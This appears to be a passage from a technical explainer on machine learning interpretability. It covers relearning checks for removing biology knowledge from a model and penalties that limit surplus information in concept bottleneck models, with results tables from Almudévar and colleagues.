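| Editing a finished model | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out related subjects as well | 92 million tokens |
| Routing, then deleting the dedicated weights | 92 million tokens |

Relearning is a demanding refit check because the whole network can adapt to recover any knowledge that is left. Shilov and colleagues found that their model took as long to relearn biology as one that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects. This is strong evidence that little of the removed knowledge remained in the other weights. But it doesn't show that a feature isolates that knowledge in the intact model's representation, because the dedicated weights write into the same residual stream as all the others.

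### Penalising surplus information

Designers of concept bottleneck models can also penalise a concept's representation for containing information beyond the concept itself. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) gives each value of a concept a fixed target, such as 3 for present and −3 for absent, and penalises the squared distance between the representation and its target. If a model represents stripes as 3.2 for zebras and 2.8 for tigers, each has a penalty of 0.04. The penalty disappears only when both values are 3, so that the representation of stripes no longer differs between the two species.

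*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a related penalty that limits how much information about the input the concept layer contains, while preserving the information that predicts the label. In principle, this puts less pressure on the network to remove the difference between zebras and tigers, because that difference predicts the label.

Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties from the concept list and measured how much information about them the representations still contained. The table shows the average share by which the representations reduced uncertainty about the withheld properties, beyond what the true concepts explain. In MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm, the label is the object's shape.

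| Penalty | MPI3D: surplus information | MPI3D: label accuracy | CUB birds: surplus information | CUB birds: label accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

Accuracy collapsed on MPI3D because the concepts contain little information about an object's shape. A model that predicts the label from yes-or-no concept values did no better, at 24.2%. The penalty didn't damage the concepts, which every model still predicted perfectly. The bird concepts contain much more information about the species, so removing surplus information reduced accuracy less there.

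The penalty directly targets leakage into a concept's representation. In a strict bottleneck, it also limits copies of that concept's information elsewhere, because the only other place for a copy is another concept's representation, where it would count as surplus. Where the true concepts are correlated, some information about one would remain in the other's representation. Almudévar and colleagues suggest recovering the lost accuracy by adding an unlabelled variable to hold the information the concepts lack. That variable would be a side channel, so the designers would have to constrain it too.
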